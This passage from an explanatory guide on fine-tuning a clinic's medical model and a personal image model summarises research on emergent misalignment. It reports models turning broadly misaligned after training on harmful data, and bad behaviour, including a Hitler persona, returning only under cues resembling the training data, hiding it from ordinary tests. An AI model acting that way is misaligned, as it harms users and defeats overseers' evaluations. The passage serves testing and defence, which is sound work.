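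Kaczér and colleagues prefer the selected answers because the penalty stopped the model from learning an unfamiliar kind of arithmetic, and steering interfered with reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from a single run, but the larger differences are probably real.

The last column matters most to the clinic. The selected answers almost eliminated misalignment on general subjects but left the medical advice as harmful as before. None of these methods makes it safe to train a medical model on bad medical advice.

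Stopping training earlier may also help. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found that emergent misalignment usually appeared after a model had nearly finished learning its task. In their medical experiments, stopping early kept untruthful answers from spreading in 67% of cases. Karin should also stop early, since overtrained DreamBooth models tend to repeat the poses in the original photographs.

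### Why good test scores can hide bad behaviour

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three common remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing in good data, training on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. All three worked well on the usual questions, but some of the bad behaviour came back when the researchers changed the questions or instructions to resemble the training data.

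In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when someone was bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. These are the rates from some of the other experiments:

| Training | Model | Ordinary questions | With cues from the training data |
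|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat answers | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat answers | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.4% |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

For the insecure-code models, the cue was an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. Training on good answers afterwards worked far better than mixing them in, but the amounts of data differed, so the comparison isn't exact.

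The teaching result qualifies the earlier finding by Betley's group that fine-tuning on insecure code did not cause broad misalignment if users asked for the code. GPT-4.1 did show some broad misalignment when the test question also mentioned preparing class materials, while GPT-4o showed almost none (0.3%).

In one experiment, inoculation created new cues for the behavior it was meant to prevent. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that normally led it to call itself Hitler in 31% of answers when a particular format was used. Training with an instruction about adopting unexpected characters when role-playing prevented this in nine of ten runs. In those nine models, repeating the instruction after training raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even telling them never to adopt unexpected characters sometimes brought the persona back.

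A likely explanation is that training lowers the loss partly by changing the model's general behaviour and partly by linking bad behaviour to a context. Good data from a different context corrects the general behaviour but does little to weaken the link. The remedies are still worth using because they usually make bad answers rarer. In the inoculation experiments, training GPT-4.1 on answers it had written itself cut the rate of bad answers from 21.6% to 11.6% when the original instruction was present.

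Researchers are trying to narrow the cues. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes adding good examples with neutral, unrelated or opposite instructions, so the model learns not to react to all of them. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) mentions a version with a password that the operator can block after training.

### Testing the base model and the fine-tuned model

Both projects should run the same tests with the same settings before and after training, to separate the effects of fine-tuning from faults the base model already had.

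The tests must cover abilities that nobody meant to change. In Oxford, Kuo and colleagues fine-tuned one of the tools for removing identifiers. The share of phone numbers it caught rose from 24% to 99%, because it learned the hospital's format for internal extensions. But the share of names it caught fell from 98% to 79%, which a test of phone numbers alone would have missed.

| Risk | The clinic's model | Karin's model |
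|---|---|---|
| Weaker refusals | Harmful medical and general requests, plus harmless ones that sound dangerous | Requests for nude or violent pictures of her |
| Bias | Pairs of patient notes that differ only in name, sex or ethnicity | Ordinary scenes with "a woman", "a man" and her special name |
| Leakage | The opening words of letters used in training, and of similar letters kept out of it | Prompts close to the training captions, checked for copied rooms and faces |
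| Behaviour that needs a cue | The refusal and bias tests again, in the format of the clinic's letters | The same scenes with and without her special name |

The model's score on the letters kept out of training measures how well it can guess. Only a clearly better score on the training letters suggests that it has memorised something.

Detecting rare failures takes many test answers. If a model misbehaves in 0.4% of answers, a test with 100 answers will miss the problem about two times in three. The clinic would need around 750 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and the prompts would have to contain the right cue.

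When a test fails, the safest response is usually to fix the data and train again from the base model. Unlearning is quicker but may leave traces of the data in the model. Karin should also keep her model file private. Altering her public photographs only weakly protects against someone else training a model on them.

### Using a company's fine-tuning service

Many developers fine-tune through a company's service, which may screen the data or the finished model. Dubiński and colleagues thank OpenAI for fine-tuning access "without safety filters" through a programme for researchers, which implies that OpenAI filters ordinary customers' jobs. Such screening may catch openly harmful data, but it is less likely to catch ordinary data that weakens refusals, or a patient's name that looks like any other name.

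What the company keeps matters at least as much to the clinic. The Houston hospital used language models through Amazon's Bedrock service, under an agreement that prompts and outputs would not be kept or used for training. That agreement covered prompting, but a fine-tuning service also has to hold the training file for a time and normally stores the finished model. The clinic should get written answers on how long the company keeps both, which staff can read flagged examples, and whether deleting the file also deletes the model. If the clinic trains the model on its own computers, it avoids sharing the letters but has to do all the screening itself.

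### Who is responsible under the EU AI Act?

The EU's AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose model to document it and summarise its training data, among other things. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that someone who fine-tunes a model becomes a provider only if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Even then, the duties cover only the modification.

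The clinic would be far below that threshold. If its letters averaged 1,000 tokens and it trained on them three times, the model would process 60 million tokens. Olmo 3's main pre-training stage used 5.9 trillion, about 100,000 times as many, and the amount of computing rises roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. If the amount of computing used to train the original model is unknown, the threshold for most general-purpose models is a third of 10²³ calculations, according to the law firm Freshfields. The clinic would use about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ calculations to fine-tune a model with 7 billion weights.

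The clinic is still responsible for what it builds. The Act has separate rules for AI systems, and the strictest apply to high-risk uses. A tool that decides which emergency patients to treat first would be high-risk, but one that only drafts letters may not be. The Commission's guidance also doesn't change other EU laws, so the clinic still has to follow privacy law when it trains on patients' letters.

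The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended the Act. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the high-risk rules now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amendment widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect some kinds of bias. This could help the clinic run the bias tests, which may need information such as patients' ethnicity.

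The most important change for projects like Karin's took effect on 2 December 2026. The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains that the Act now bans supplying or using AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent. The ban could apply to someone who trains a model like Karin's on a colleague's photographs to make such images, but it is not aimed at Karin's model of her own face. It is less clear whether a LoRA file shared without the rest of the generator counts as an AI system.
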